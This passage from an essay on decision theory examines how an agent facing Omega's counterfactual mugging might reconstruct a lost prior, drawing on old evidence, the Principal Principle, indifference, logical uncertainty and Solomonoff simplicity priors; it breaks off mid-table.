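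Dispositions help even less in the simple mugging. There are only two worlds, so only a response to evidence that doesn't reveal how the coin landed could connect them. The agent would already have to know the missing number to know how it would respond to such evidence. If it can respond to evidence only by conditioning its present credences, it has no response that connects the two worlds, because those credences already put tails at 1.

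### Plans and dispositions

A response to evidence can also mislead the agent about its prior, depending on whether the response is a plan or a disposition. Horowitz (2025), in *Plans, Learning, and Deferring*, argues that conditioning is a bad plan but a good disposition, because people judge a plan by the results they expect if they carry it out. To carry out a plan for responding to evidence E, a person must learn E and then adopt the planned belief. The fact that they learned E and the fact that they adopted the belief can both bear on what is true.

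In her main example, she is choosing a pet from a green lizard, a red salamander and a spotted salamander. If you learn that she chose a salamander, you should presumably give red and spotted equal probability. But suppose she likes you to be right and can match her choice to your beliefs. If you are sure the pet is red, she picks the red salamander, and if you are undecided, she tosses a coin. The more accurate plan is then to become certain of red when you learn that she chose a salamander, because her choice will make you right. Anyone who worked backwards from that plan would conclude that you had given the spotted salamander a prior of zero.

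Even without a self-fulfilling belief, an agent can be more likely to learn E in some worlds than in others. Suppose the agent would always hear that there was no anti-mugger if there was a mugger, but only half the time if the coin landed tails. Its best plan for responding to that news would use odds of 5 to 6 on tails against the mugger, instead of 5 to 3. If it later forgot why it had chosen these odds and combined them with its response to learning heads, it would infer that its prior probability of tails had been one third, when it had actually been one half.

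Horowitz thinks we can judge dispositions from the outside, by whether they fit what the person already believed. Connie and Donnie are both confident that a particular pet is green if it is a lizard. Connie is disposed to become confident that it is green when she learns that it is a lizard, while Donnie is disposed to become confident that it is blue. Horowitz objects that Donnie's new belief is inaccurate by his own lights.

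Donnie's dispositions would misrepresent his prior. He might notice if his responses failed the loop test, but responses can pass that test and still not match what he believed. An agent that has overwritten its prior cannot find out whether it resembles Connie or Donnie, because it would have to compare its dispositions with its old conditional credences, which it no longer has.

### Imagining the evidence away

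Instead of consulting a general rule, the agent could ask what it would believe now if it didn't know how the coin had landed. Philosophers of science have studied this question because of the *problem of old evidence*. Astronomers had known about an anomaly in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein showed that general relativity explains it, and he took the explanation as strong support for the theory. But anyone who is already certain of a piece of evidence E has P(H|E) = P(H) for every hypothesis H, so E can't raise the probability of any theory. Clark Glymour used such cases to argue that the Bayesian account of confirmation fails, as Garber puts it, "at what it was thought to do best".

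Colin Howson proposed measuring the support E gives to a theory by the credences a person would have if they did not have E as evidence. Meacham, drawing on David Christensen, objects that there are several ways to fill in this counterfactual. The agent facing Omega has the same difficulty. If the agent didn't know that the coin had landed tails, that might be because no one had tossed the coin yet, in which case its credence in heads would be 0.5, or because the coin had landed heads and Omega had told it so, in which case its credence would be 1.

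The counterfactual also seems to give the wrong answer in some cases, because losing a piece of knowledge can change how a person reasons as well as what they know. Patrick Maher imagines an author who knows that her work is popular and takes this as a sign that it is important. If she did not know it was popular, she would not regard popularity as a sign of importance. Howson's proposal then implies that popularity is not evidence of importance for her, even given her actual beliefs.

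Maher (1996) thinks the vagueness of the counterfactual matters less than it might seem, because we can decide whether E supports H without a precise probability function, as long as every plausible one gives the same answer. He adds that we could accept, as Howson does, that confirmation is sometimes indeterminate. The same defence works for the simple mugging, since 0.5 and 1 are both well above the payment threshold of 1/101.

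An agent who sets aside one piece of evidence also has to decide what else to set aside. Omega asks for money only if the coin lands tails. If the agent sets aside the result of the toss but keeps the fact that Omega asked, it can still infer tails, and the probability of heads stays at zero. Christensen raised a similar problem about old evidence. Let H be "E or F". Someone who sets aside E but keeps F is still certain of H, so E seems to give H no support. If they set aside all their evidence, they may lose the background knowledge that made E relevant to a hypothesis.

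Meacham, building on work by Maher and by Eells and Fitelson, lets the context determine which background evidence to keep. In counterfactual mugging, it is natural to keep the rules of the game and set aside the result of the coin toss and the request for money. It is less clear whether to keep the knowledge that the agent has met Omega rather than No-mega, who rewards people for refusing. Setting that knowledge aside could make refusing the better policy, and the counterfactual question doesn't determine whether to keep it.

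In *Putting on the Garber Style?*, Howson held that the problem of old evidence had a straightforward, classically Bayesian solution. He later concluded that the subjective Bayesian theory "cannot solve" the problem, a change of mind that *The Conversion of Subjective Bayesian, Colin Howson, & the problem of old evidence* (2017) presents as somewhat surprising. Pregel (2023) criticises a more recent use of Howson's original proposal. Scientists who gain confidence in a theory by discovering that it explains E know E all along, so credences with E removed can't explain why their confidence rose.

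### Possibilities the agent had never considered

Some worlds have no weight to recover because the agent had never thought of them. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) gives the example of Columbus, who could not have assigned a probability to finding a new continent. The paper defines a state of the world as a list of the consequences of each available act. With two acts and two possible consequences, there are four states. Discovering a third consequence increases the number to nine, and discovering a third act splits each of the four states in two.

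Karni and Vierø derive a rule they call reverse Bayesianism from axioms about how preferences carry over when the set of states grows. The rule lowers the probabilities of the old states in proportion to make room for the new ones, so the ratios between old states don't change. Someone who gives two theories 0.4 and 0.6, and then gives 0.5 to a newly discovered third theory, should reduce the first two to 0.2 and 0.3. The same rule applies when a person learns that something they had considered impossible can happen. Their example is the French doctors in Panama who stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants out, without knowing that the mosquitoes breeding in the water carried yellow fever.

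As in the mixture theorem, the total probability of the new states and how it is divided among them remain open. Karni and Vierø respond that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't determine a person's starting prior either.

Macé and colleagues report an objection by Mahtani and by Steele and Stefánsson that becoming aware of a new possibility can affect how likely the old ones are relative to each other. Suppose an agent facing counterfactual mugging has considered only tails and "heads with a mugger", and gives each 0.5 because the coin is fair. It then thinks of the anti-mugger and gives it 0.3. Keeping the old ratio, as reverse Bayesianism requires, would leave tails and the mugger with 0.35 each, so paying would have an ex ante value of $465. But the anti-mugger appears only on heads, and the coin is still fair, so tails should stay at 0.5 and the mugger should drop to 0.2. Paying is then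 worth −$1,050. The agent could reconcile this with reverse Bayesianism by saying that its old state was simply "heads", which has now split in two. But then whether it should pay under the rule depends on how it describes what it used to believe.

Macé and colleagues allow an agent that discovers a new possibility to construct a prior that doesn't preserve the old ratios. The agent then follows the policy with the highest ex ante value under that prior, among the policies consistent with its past actions.

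They illustrate this with a game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or keep going. Alice's opponent moves first. He predicts her policy, and he swerves if he expects her to keep going whatever he does. Alice has thought only of this kind of opponent, so she plans never to swerve. Then she sees him keep going, and it occurs to her that he may be a driver who never swerves. Her utility is −10 in a crash, −1 if she swerves when he doesn't, and 0 if he swerves and she keeps going. If p is the prior probability that he is such a driver, her original policy has an expected utility of −10p, while swerving when he keeps going has an expected utility of −1. She should change her policy if p is above 1/10.

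Alice never had a value for p, so she has no earlier opinion to recover or be wrong about. If she treats the two kinds of driver as equally likely, p is 1/2 and she should swerve. If she considers how each kind of driver might have come about and settles on 0.05, she should keep going, even though she can see that he hasn't swerved. Macé and colleagues mention indifference and a preference for simple or natural hypotheses as possible principles. They suggest that a general procedure for setting priors would be a useful starting point, although it would often require too much computation.

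## Known chances and symmetry

An agent can condition on a coin having landed tails without becoming less confident that the coin was fair. It may be able to use that belief to work out what probability heads should have had before the toss. If the agent doesn't know the chances, it may still remember that two possibilities looked alike before it learned which was actual, and give them equal weight.

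### From chances to credences

Lewis, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, starts with a questionnaire about a coin that someone will toss at noon. You are certain that the chance of heads is 50 percent, so your credence in heads should be 50 percent. If you learn that the coin landed heads in 86 of its last 100 tosses but stay certain about the chance, your credence shouldn't change. In the afternoon, a fairly reliable witness tells you that the coin fell heads. Your credence should now be close to 100 percent, although you are still certain that the chance just before noon was 50 percent.

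The agent facing Omega is in the same position as you are in the afternoon. To get from the old chance to a prior, it can use the rule that Lewis called the *Principal Principle*. Let C be any reasonable initial credence function, X the proposition that the chance of A at time t is x, and E any *admissible* evidence, meaning evidence that bears on A only by bearing on its chance. Then

C(A | X and E) = x.

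The 86 heads are admissible evidence, but the witness's report is not. What people ordinarily learn before a toss is admissible, so an agent that was certain the coin was fair should have given heads a prior of 0.5, which is well above the payment threshold.

This does not invert conditioning. A second agent could also have been certain that the coin was fair, but unreasonably given heads a probability of 0.001. After the toss, both agents are certain that the coin was fair and landed tails, so their posteriors can be identical. The mixture theorem allows both priors. The Principal Principle excludes the second only by adding a premise about how credences ought to follow chances. To recover what it actually used to believe, the agent must also assume that it was reasonable at the time.

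The Principal Principle applies to the agent's prior, not to present credences. Meacham (2010), in *Two Mistakes Regarding The Principal Principle*, shows that applying it to present credences leads to a contradiction. Someone who has seen a coin land tails, and knows that the chance of tails was 1/2, would have to give tails a credence of both 1 and 1/2. Meacham calls this a natural mistake and notes that Lewis himself made it in a later paper.

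Chances change over time, so the agent also has to choose which one to use. In one of Lewis's examples, you enter a labyrinth at 11:00 with a 42 percent chance of reaching the centre by noon. By 11:30 you have taken some bad turns and the chance has fallen to 26 percent. Suppose you fail, and Omega asks for $5,000, saying that it would have paid you $10,000 if you had succeeded. Paying is the better policy if the prior probability of success was above one third, so it is better to pay if you use the 11:00 chance and to refuse if you use the 11:30 chance. The principle holds for both times, so the agent can't use it to decide how far back to go.

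Nesov's stipulation that the coin is deterministic causes a further problem. As Weisberg notes, Lewis's view allows only chances of 0 and 1 if physics is deterministic. On that view, the chance of tails was 1 all along, so the true chance gives the agent no reason to pay. Classical statistical mechanics does assign intermediate chances to deterministic systems, and Meacham thinks the rest of Lewis's theory doesn't require him to deny them. Someone who denies them can still argue from symmetry that the agent should have given heads and tails equal credence before the toss, because it had no idea whether the chance of heads was 0 or 1.

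Wroński, Gyenis and Cocchiaro (2025), in *Formal consistency of the Principal Principle revisited*, describe the principle as one of the few generally accepted norms of Bayesian rationality, though they argue that philosophers should rethink or drop its condition about admissible evidence. Belot (2024), in *Unprincipled*, examines five simple theories that reduce chances to patterns in what actually happens. For some of them, no prior satisfies even a weak version of the principle, and no prior that a computer could calculate satisfies it for any of the five. His results concern infinite histories of events, so they are a weak reason to doubt the 0.5 for a single toss.

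### Three coins

Agents are often unsure what the chance was. In Lewis's last question, someone has a credence of 0.27 that the chance of heads is 50 percent, 0.22 that it is 35 percent and 0.51 that it is 80 percent. Averaging the chances with these weights gives heads a probability of 62 percent.

Suppose this person then sees the coin land tails and forgets the prior. The three hypotheses have credences of about 0.355, 0.376 and 0.268. Averaging with these weights gives heads a probability of only 52 percent, because tails is evidence against a bias towards heads. But each hypothesis gave tails some chance (0.5, 0.65 and 0.2), so the person can reverse the update, as with the drawers seen in poor light, and recover the earlier probability of 62 percent.

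The method recovers less if one of the hypotheses gave tails no chance at all. Suppose the coin is either fair, two-tailed or two-headed.

| Coin | Prior | Chance of tails | Credence after tails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fair | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Two-tailed | 0.1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Two-headed | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

Dividing the last column by the chances of tails gives 1.6 for the fair coin and 0.2 for the two-tailed one, which restores their 8 to 1 ratio. For the two-headed coin, the division is zero over zero. If its unknown prior was h, the other two coins shared 1 − h in the ratio 8 to 1, and the prior probability of heads was

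(1 − h) × 8/9 × 1/2 + h = 4/9 + 5h/9.

The agent therefore knows only that heads had a prior probability of at least 4/9, which is enough for it to pay Omega. Even if h was zero, the policy of paying was worth about $4,389, and any weight on the two-headed coin makes it worth more.

If the agent now gives the fair coin a credence of f and the two-tailed coin the rest, then by the same calculation heads had a prior of at least f/(1 + f). At the standard stakes, the agent should therefore pay whenever f is above 1 percent. At higher stakes, the decision can also depend on h, the prior for the two-headed coin. If Omega asked for $9,000, the agent should pay only if heads had a prior above 9/19, or about 0.474. When f is 0.8, the lower bound is only 4/9, so the agent would also have to know that h was above 1/19.

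As before, knowing about the coin doesn't tell the agent how likely it was to meet an anti-mugger.

### The principle of indifference

An agent that knows no chances can try to use symmetry. Under the *principle of indifference*, alternatives are equally probable, relative to what we know, if we know of no reason to expect one rather than another (John Maynard Keynes's version, quoted in Drory (2015), *Failure and Uses of Jaynes’ Principle of Transformation Groups*). With N alternatives, each gets a probability of 1/N, so someone who knows only that a coin has two sides should give heads a probability of one half.

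Weisberg distinguishes two ways to read the principle. It might tell an agent with no evidence how to spread its probability over every way the universe could be, but no one has stated it for a set of possibilities that large. Or it might apply to agents whose evidence doesn't favour any of the alternatives in question, but "doesn't favour" is hard to define except as meaning that the alternatives already have equal probabilities. An agent facing Omega would also again have to decide which evidence to set aside.

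A larger problem is that the answer depends on how one lists the alternatives. Suppose that Omega tosses a coin of unknown bias ten times. It would have paid $10,000 if all ten tosses had landed heads, and it asks for $100 because they did not. If the 1,024 possible sequences are equally likely, ten heads has a probability of 1/1,024, and the policy of paying was worth about −$90. If instead the 11 possible totals of heads, from zero to ten, are equally likely, the probability is 1/11, and the policy was worth about $818.

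Rudolf Carnap had a reason to prefer treating the totals as equally likely. As Weisberg explains, if all sequences are equally likely, nine heads in a row leave the probability of a tenth at one half, so the agent can never learn from the coin's record. If the totals are equally likely, and each total's probability is shared equally among its sequences, the probability of a tenth head rises to 10/11. That is more sensible for a coin of unknown bias. For a coin known to be fair, the Principal Principle favours treating the sequences as equally likely, so the probability of a tenth head should stay at one half.

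The two principles can also conflict directly. Suppose a coin has a 0.9 chance of landing heads, and a world specifies both this chance and the outcome. Treating the heads world and the tails world alike gives heads a probability of one half, while the Principal Principle gives it 0.9. Gallow (2022) argues in *Indifference to anti-Humean chances* that no prior can satisfy both principles if chances are more than patterns in what happens. He also considers an alternative, which is to be indifferent only about what happens and leave the chances out of the description. For a single toss, an agent could do this by giving equal weight to a 0.9 chance of heads and a 0.1 chance of heads, which makes the overall probability of heads one half.

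Hawthorne, Landes, Wallmann and Williamson argue that the Principal Principle implies a version of the principle of indifference. If their argument succeeded, anyone who accepted a probability of 0.5 for heads on a fair coin would also be committed to some arguments from symmetry. *The Principal Principle does not imply the Principle of Indifference* (2017) rejects their argument, as do Wroński and colleagues.

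### Bertrand's paradox

In 1889, the mathematician Joseph Bertrand asked about a circle with an equilateral triangle drawn inside it. How likely is a random chord of the circle to be longer than a side of the triangle? A chord is longer if its midpoint is less than half a radius from the centre. At least three answers seem reasonable:

- If the chord's distance from the centre is equally likely to be anything from zero to a full radius, the answer is 1/2.
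- If one end of the chord is fixed and every direction from there is equally likely, the answer is 1/3, because the triangle's angle at that point takes up 60 of the 180 degrees.
- If the midpoint is equally likely to be anywhere inside the circle, the answer is 1/4, because a circle with half the radius has a quarter of the area.

An agent that had lost its prior for a long chord could pay Omega $100 without choosing between these answers, since all of them are far above 1/101. If Omega asked for $4,000, the agent would have to choose, because the policy of paying would be worth $3,000 if the probability was 1/2 and about $667 if it was 1/3, but would lose $500 if it was 1/4.

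Shackel, in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, says there are exactly two strategies for resolving the paradox. One is to say that "a random chord" covers several different problems, each with its own answer. He argues that Marinoff's attempt at this fails. The other is to show that there is only one problem, with one answer. Jaynes (1973), in *The Well-Posed Problem*, tries this by applying indifference to problems instead of events, so that two people whose problems are the same in every stated respect should assign the same probabilities.

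Bertrand doesn't mention the circle's orientation, size or position. Jaynes infers that the answer can't depend on them if there is a definite answer at all. He imagines someone tossing long straws at a circle of radius R, and looks for the probability density f of the chord's midpoint at a distance r from the centre. Since orientation doesn't matter, f depends only on r. Since size doesn't matter either, it must have the form

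f(r) = q r^(q−2) / (2πR^q)

for some positive number q. The probability that the midpoint lies within half a radius is then (1/2)^q. This allows the first answer (q = 1) and the third (q = 2), but excludes the uniform distribution over directions that gives 1/3. Finally, a straw that crosses two overlapping circles makes a different chord in each, and the same density must work for both. Only q = 1 satisfies this, so the answer is 1/2. Jaynes and a colleague tossed broom straws at a five-inch circle on the floor, and the chord lengths from 128 successful tosses fitted his formula closely.

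Drory replies that the choice to toss straws had already settled the question, because the effect of moving the circle depends on how the chord was chosen. A straw stays where it is when the circle moves, but a chord picked by marking a point on the circle and then choosing an angle moves with the circle. Drory derives all three of Bertrand's answers from the same symmetries by changing how the chord is selected. His objection seems right, and it means that Jaynes's experiment confirms an answer about tossed straws rather than about chords in general.

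Jaynes admits he can't solve a similar puzzle about water and wine. In Weisberg's version, a container holds 10cc of a mixture with at least 1cc of each, and the question is how likely it is to contain at least 5cc of wine. Jaynes's method gives 1/2 when applied to the ratio of wine to water or of water to wine. Applying the same density to wine's share of the mixture gives about 0.27. Jaynes suggests that the problem leaves so much unspecified that no answer could respect every symmetry. Weisberg objects that what we ought to believe can't depend on how someone phrases the question.

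Van Fraassen considers it settled that the principle of indifference can't assign unique probabilities. Jaynes thinks giving up the principle entirely would be a mistake, because physicists have used it to make correct predictions. James Clerk Maxwell used it to predict the viscosity of gases without any data on how often molecules had particular positions or speeds. But a physicist can test the prediction, whereas an agent that has lost its prior has nothing to check its reconstructed prior against. Symmetry is most convincing for something like a coin, where there is one natural way to list the alternatives, and much less convincing for the mugger and the anti-mugger, whom the agent could describe in many ways.

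### A digit of pi

Omega can also base the game on a mathematical fact. Suppose it calculates a distant digit of pi, shows the agent a proof that the digit is even, and asks for $100. It adds that it would have paid $10,000 if the digit had been odd, provided it had predicted that the agent would pay if the digit was even.

If a coin lands tails, there is still a possible world in which it lands heads, but there is no possible world in which this digit is odd, because that would contradict arithmetic. The mixture theorem spreads the lost probability over the worlds outside E, and here there are none. An agent that knew every consequence of its axioms would have given "odd" a probability of zero from the start, so it would have lost no probability. Only an agent with limited time to calculate could have thought that the digit might be odd. The Principal Principle doesn't help either, since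 the chance of the digit being odd was always zero.

Symmetry suggests a probability of one half that the digit is odd. Five of the ten digits are odd, and before the calculation, the agent knew no reason to expect an odd digit rather than an even one. Swapping "odd" and "even" throughout what it knew about this digit would change nothing. But the definition of pi already determines whether the digit is odd. To get one half, the agent must set aside the proof while keeping enough mathematics to understand the game.

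*Two Types of Updatelessness*, a post by Demski, describes this as needing to be ignorant enough to pay but not so ignorant that one does "some random thing". It considers a game that depends on whether a large number is prime, and asks whether the agent should keep the simple tests for primes that it knows, and if so, how many. The answer can change the decision. Suppose Omega shows the agent a 100-digit number, proves that it is not prime, and says that it would have paid $10,000 if the number had been prime. About one in 230 numbers of that size is prime.

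| What the agent keeps | Probability of a prime | Ex ante value of paying |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The number's size | 1/230 | −$56 |
| Also that it is odd | 2/230 | −$12 |
| Also that it isn't divisible by 3 | 3/230 | $32 |
| The whole proof | 0 | −$100 |

Symmetry doesn't determine how much mathematics the agent should keep, but whether it should pay depends on that amount. It should refuse if it keeps almost none, pay if it keeps a little more, and refuse if it keeps all of it.

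A commenter on *Two Types of Updatelessness* found a difficulty with stopping at whatever the agent can't work out quickly. The commenter writes the game as a program in which a mathematical statement replaces the coin, and Omega asks for money if the statement is true. The agent can search only short proofs. Omega can search medium-length proofs, which are enough to simulate the agent, but only a long proof can settle the statement. The agent can prove that paying brings −100 if the statement is true and 10,000 if it is false, so it pays. But it can't work out what refusing would bring. Omega rewards any agent for which it can prove "if the statement is true, this agent pays". If Omega could prove that the statement was false, it could prove this conditional even for agents that refuse. The agent can't rule that out, because an agent too weak to settle the statement is also too weak to prove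 that it is hard to settle.

One reply is that the agent could guess from experience that the statement is hard. It could briefly run logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved them, and then choose a policy. But if it stops too soon, its probabilities may be very poor, and if it runs the method for too long, it will learn the answer and refuse. According to *Two Types of Updatelessness*, there is no obvious line between too soon and too long.

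Another commenter suggests that the agent rely on its real uncertainty about how Omega picks its statements. Suppose Omega says that it would have paid if the second prime number were 4. An agent could pretend to be ignorant enough to find this plausible, but paying on that basis would be strange. If Omega looks for complicated falsehoods, the agent should refuse. A reply allows that paying might be sensible if Omega uses a fair process that is equally likely to select a truth.

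This works well for pi if Omega picks the position of the digit at random, say from the first million. About half of those digits are odd, so Omega had roughly an even chance of picking an odd one. The agent can use the Principal Principle without setting aside any mathematics, because the alternative is an ordinary possible world in which Omega picked a different position. If Omega had always intended to use this particular digit, there is no such world, and the agent must again pretend not to know something it has proved.

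### Separating observations from mathematics

The agent could avoid choosing which mathematics to forget by removing everything it had learned by observation from its reconstructed prior and keeping everything it had learned by reasoning. It would then pay when a coin landed tails but refuse to pay once it had proved that a digit was even.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who described how agents might race to make commitments, doubts that the two kinds of evidence are so distinct. Many cases seem to involve both. For instance, one agent might work out the digit by hand while another reads it from a calculator. They reach the same conclusion, but only the second relied on observing a screen. If both set aside their observations, the second would pay Omega and the first would refuse.

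Kokotajlo also thinks that removing only observations leaves much of the original difficulty. Agents with limited time keep discovering new arguments and possibilities, so the priors they reconstruct keep changing, and rivals can try to influence those changes. Defenders of reconstructed priors respond that any decision theory that assigns probabilities to unproved mathematical statements has trouble with this.

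Wei Dai's updateless theory, by contrast, also covers mathematical beliefs, according to *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, a 2025 essay. If an agent should keep the commitments it would have made given its earlier beliefs about the world, it seems natural to include its earlier beliefs about mathematics. The agent then pays for the digit of pi even after seeing the proof.

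### Paying forever

Demski's version of the game in which Omega returns every week because of a single coin toss is harder to accept when a digit of pi replaces the coin. *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*, another version of Demski's essay, offers this variant to readers who would happily keep paying in the coin version. An agent that started with even odds on the digit pays $100 every week, forever, for the sake of a case it can prove is contradictory.

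Not everyone finds this absurd. One commenter on the essay thinks the updateless answer is fine in the repeated game. Another would pay every time for the coin but leans toward never paying for pi. A third asks about an agent that would have calculated the digit on day 1,000 anyway. It would have refused to pay if Omega had first appeared on day 1,001, so perhaps it should stop paying then. Demski replies that the game is more compelling for a distant digit of pi than for an early one.

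*A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* considers a rule called "eventual learning". The agent still chooses updatelessly, but it gradually moves to priors that include more of what it has observed, until it has taken every particular fact into account. If it took two years to include Omega's answer, it would pay 104 times and then stop. Demski doesn't fully endorse the rule. An agent that expects to stop has a reason to change itself to keep paying, because the remaining payments are worth making by its original prior. Demski answers that no one has proved that a fully updateless agent would keep its own decision rule either.

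Bargaining between the two branches could also limit the payments. Scott Garrabrant and another researcher, Diffractor, suggested this approach to Demski. *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* gives an example in which the agent has $500 and Omega will come five times. The agent chooses how often to pay by maximising the product of its final wealth in the two branches.

| Payments | Wealth if Omega pays | Wealth if Omega charges | Product |
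| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The agent pays twice and then refuses. But the calculation assumes that both branches would get nothing if they failed to agree, and the branch that Omega charges would actually keep its $500.

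*Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* objects that an updateless agent may follow a bad strategy forever because it was once wrong about mathematics. Suppose the agent in the prime number game had made an arithmetic error and assigned its number a 2 percent probability of being prime, when its methods should have given 1/230. By its mistaken prior, paying was worth $102. The agent later finds the error and corrects its beliefs, but its policy still depends on the earlier probability, so it keeps paying every week.

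An agent could avoid this by correcting its prior whenever it found a mistake, but it would need a way to tell mistakes from ignorance, since the proof that the number isn't prime also corrects the earlier probability. According to *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, Garrabrant sees the relation between an agent's past and present selves as closely analogous to the problem of aligning an AI with its designers. On this analogy, the present self should serve the earlier one's aims without copying its errors.

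The essay favors an evidential decision theory that chooses policies using everything the agent currently knows. Such an agent would commit to paying in games it expected to face, and could use all the mathematics it had learned by the time of each commitment. It might still commit too early, while it knew very little. An agent that has overwritten its old prior can follow this approach because it doesn't require that prior. If no earlier commitment covered Omega's offer, the agent would refuse.

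## Simplicity

An agent with no known chance or useful symmetry can still compare worlds by how complicated they are. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff turned the preference for simple explanations into a formula that gives a probability to anything a computer can describe. The formula uses only the length of the descriptions, so an agent can apply it even to a world it has ruled out. If the agent's old prior followed the formula, the agent could recompute the weights that conditioning erased.

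### The universal prior

Descriptions need a language, and the formula takes its language from a *universal machine*, a computer that can do whatever any other computer can do if it gets the right program. Programs are strings of 0s and 1s, and no program is the beginning of another. A program describes a world if it prints a complete record of that world. The *universal prior* of a world w is

m(w) = the sum of 2^(−|p|) over all programs p that print w,

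where |p| is the length of p in bits. This is the probability that the machine would print w if someone chose each bit of its program by tossing a fair coin (which applies indifference to descriptions instead of worlds).

The shortest program that produces a world w contributes most to m(w). If its length is K(w), then m(w) is within a constant factor of 2^(−K(w)), a result that *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) sets out in an appendix. Each extra bit in a world's shortest description therefore roughly halves the world's probability. The probabilities add up to less than one because some programs never finish, but this doesn't affect the odds between worlds.

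*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses such a prior over whole universes that include the agent, and shows that it favours universes whose inhabitants resemble one another, since these take fewer bits to describe. The prior should likewise favour a world in which Omega contains an accurate model of the agent, because the same code can describe both the agent and the model.

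### Seven bits

The lengths depend on the *reference machine*, which is the machine that supplies the language. The *invariance theorem* says that for any two universal machines U and V, there is a constant c such that K measured on U and K measured on V differ by at most c for every world. The constant exists because U can run any V program with an interpreter for V in front of it, and the interpreter has the same length for every program.

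A constant difference in program length becomes a constant factor in probability. If the interpreters in both directions are 100 bits long, changing the machine can multiply or divide a world's probability by at most 2¹⁰⁰. The odds between two worlds can change by a factor of up to 2²⁰⁰, since one world's probability may rise while the other's falls.

The agent facing Omega needs far more precision than that. It should pay if its prior odds against heads were shorter than 100 to 1. The table treats heads and tails as single worlds with probabilities proportional to 2^(−K), and 100 is about 2^6.6, so the agent should pay if heads takes at most about 6.6 bits more to describe than tails.

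| Extra bits needed to describe heads | Prior probability of heads | Ex ante value of paying |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1/2 | $4,950 |
| 3 | 1/9 | $1,022 |
| 6 | 1/65 | $55 |
| 7 | 1/129 | −$22 |
| 10 | 1/1,025 | −$90 |

Switching to a machine that makes the shortest program for heads seven bits longer relative to the one for tails can therefore reverse the choice. Suppose that on machine U both programs are 1,000 bits long. Machine V drops the first bit of any program that starts with 1 and runs the rest as U would. It also prints the tails world when it reads a string of 994 zeros. V can do everything U can, but heads now takes 1,001 bits and tails takes 994. A shorter string of zeros would widen the gap. Sterkenburg (2026) notes in *Solomonoff Induction* that for a given sequence the difference between two machines can be "literally anything".

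V is obviously rigged, and one could exclude it by requiring a machine to have a short interpreter on some machine that everyone accepts. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that this only moves the choice to the accepted machine. It is also hard to imagine a requirement strict enough to leave less than seven bits of freedom, the length of one standard ASCII character.

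Even on a fixed machine, the answer depends on how the worlds differ. If a program has to list the results of random tosses, heads and tails should take one bit each, and the agent should pay. But Nesov's coin is deterministic. Suppose a short program generates the actual history, including the toss landing tails. A program that prints a history departing from this one only at the toss needs an extra instruction specifying where to depart. Picking out one event among 10³⁰ takes about 100 bits, so that heads world has almost no weight. The agent can reply that it doesn't know which program generates its world, and that heads may be about as common as tails among all the programs that fit what it saw before the toss. It then has to judge the total weight of those programs, which is much harder than comparing two descriptions.

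### Evidence from before and after the toss

For prediction, a few bits matter much less. Suppose a machine makes the true theory seven bits longer than its rival, so the odds against the true theory start at 128 to 1. If each observation is twice as likely on the true theory as on its rival, seven observations make the odds even, and ten more make them 1,024 to 1 in the true theory's favour. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, hold that the choice of machine is a problem only for short sequences of data.

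The agent facing Omega gets no such correction after the toss. Every heads world contradicts what the agent has already seen, so later observations cannot change the prior odds between heads and tails, or between one heads world and another. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* accepts that reasonable priors will tend to agree eventually, but says that updatelessness throws this argument "out the window".

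For an ordinary coin, however, data from before the toss can help determine the prior odds. If the heads world and the tails world share a long history, their prior odds are the odds a predictor would have given for the toss after seeing that history. By then, predictors using different machines will usually agree. Rathmanner and Hutter recommend putting everything one knows in front of the sequence to be predicted, and the agent could do this if it left out the result of the toss.

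But agreement in the long run does not guarantee agreement on a particular toss. A forecast's loss is standardly measured as −log₂ of the probability it gave to what happened. Sterkenburg shows that the total loss of a mixture of predictors never exceeds that of any one of them by more than a constant, however long the sequence. Suppose that constant is 200 bits for a predictor in the mixture that rightly treats every toss as fair. The mixture could still put the odds against heads at 128 to 1 on some tosses. Each such forecast adds about 2.5 bits of extra loss on average, so the mixture could make about 80 of them. Eighty bad forecasts hardly matter over a lifetime of predictions, but an agent that meets Omega once may meet it on one of those tosses.

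Worlds that share little history with the actual one don't benefit from earlier data either. Demski doubts that a simplicity prior would do much to exclude Lizard World, where lizards reward people for acting on updated beliefs.

Decision-makers can be vulnerable to a bad machine even without a predictor. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* considers AIXI, an idealised agent that chooses actions using a universal prior. Changing the machine causes a predictor to make only a constant number of extra errors, but AIXI has no invariance theorem, and a bad machine can have drastic consequences for it.

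### Checking the prior against present beliefs

An agent can partly test whether its old prior was a simplicity prior. Let S be the simplicity prior, rescaled to sum to one, and let Q be the agent's posterior after learning E. If S was the old prior, then

S(w) / S(E) = Q(w) for every world w in E.

If the equation fails, then either S was not the agent's prior or the agent did not reach Q by conditioning on E. We learn much less if it holds, because every candidate tQ + (1 − t)R also satisfies it. In the simple mugging the equation can't fail, because tails is the only world left after conditioning and so both sides equal 1.

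Suppose the test fails. The agent can adopt S completely, so that its reconstructed prior is

P(w) = S(w) for every world w,

and its present beliefs become S conditioned on E. Or it can splice the two, keeping its own beliefs about the surviving worlds and borrowing only t and R from S:

P(w) = S(E) × Q(w) if w is in E, and P(w) = S(w) if it is not.

The two methods can lead to different choices. Suppose that after tails, Omega asks for a sealed envelope of the agent's own money, which holds either $1,000 or $6,000. On heads, Omega would have paid $10,000 to an agent disposed to hand the envelope over. The agent now thinks $6,000 is twice as likely as $1,000, but S assigns the reverse odds.

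| World | Simplicity prior | Splice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tails, $1,000 in the envelope | 1/2 | 1/4 |
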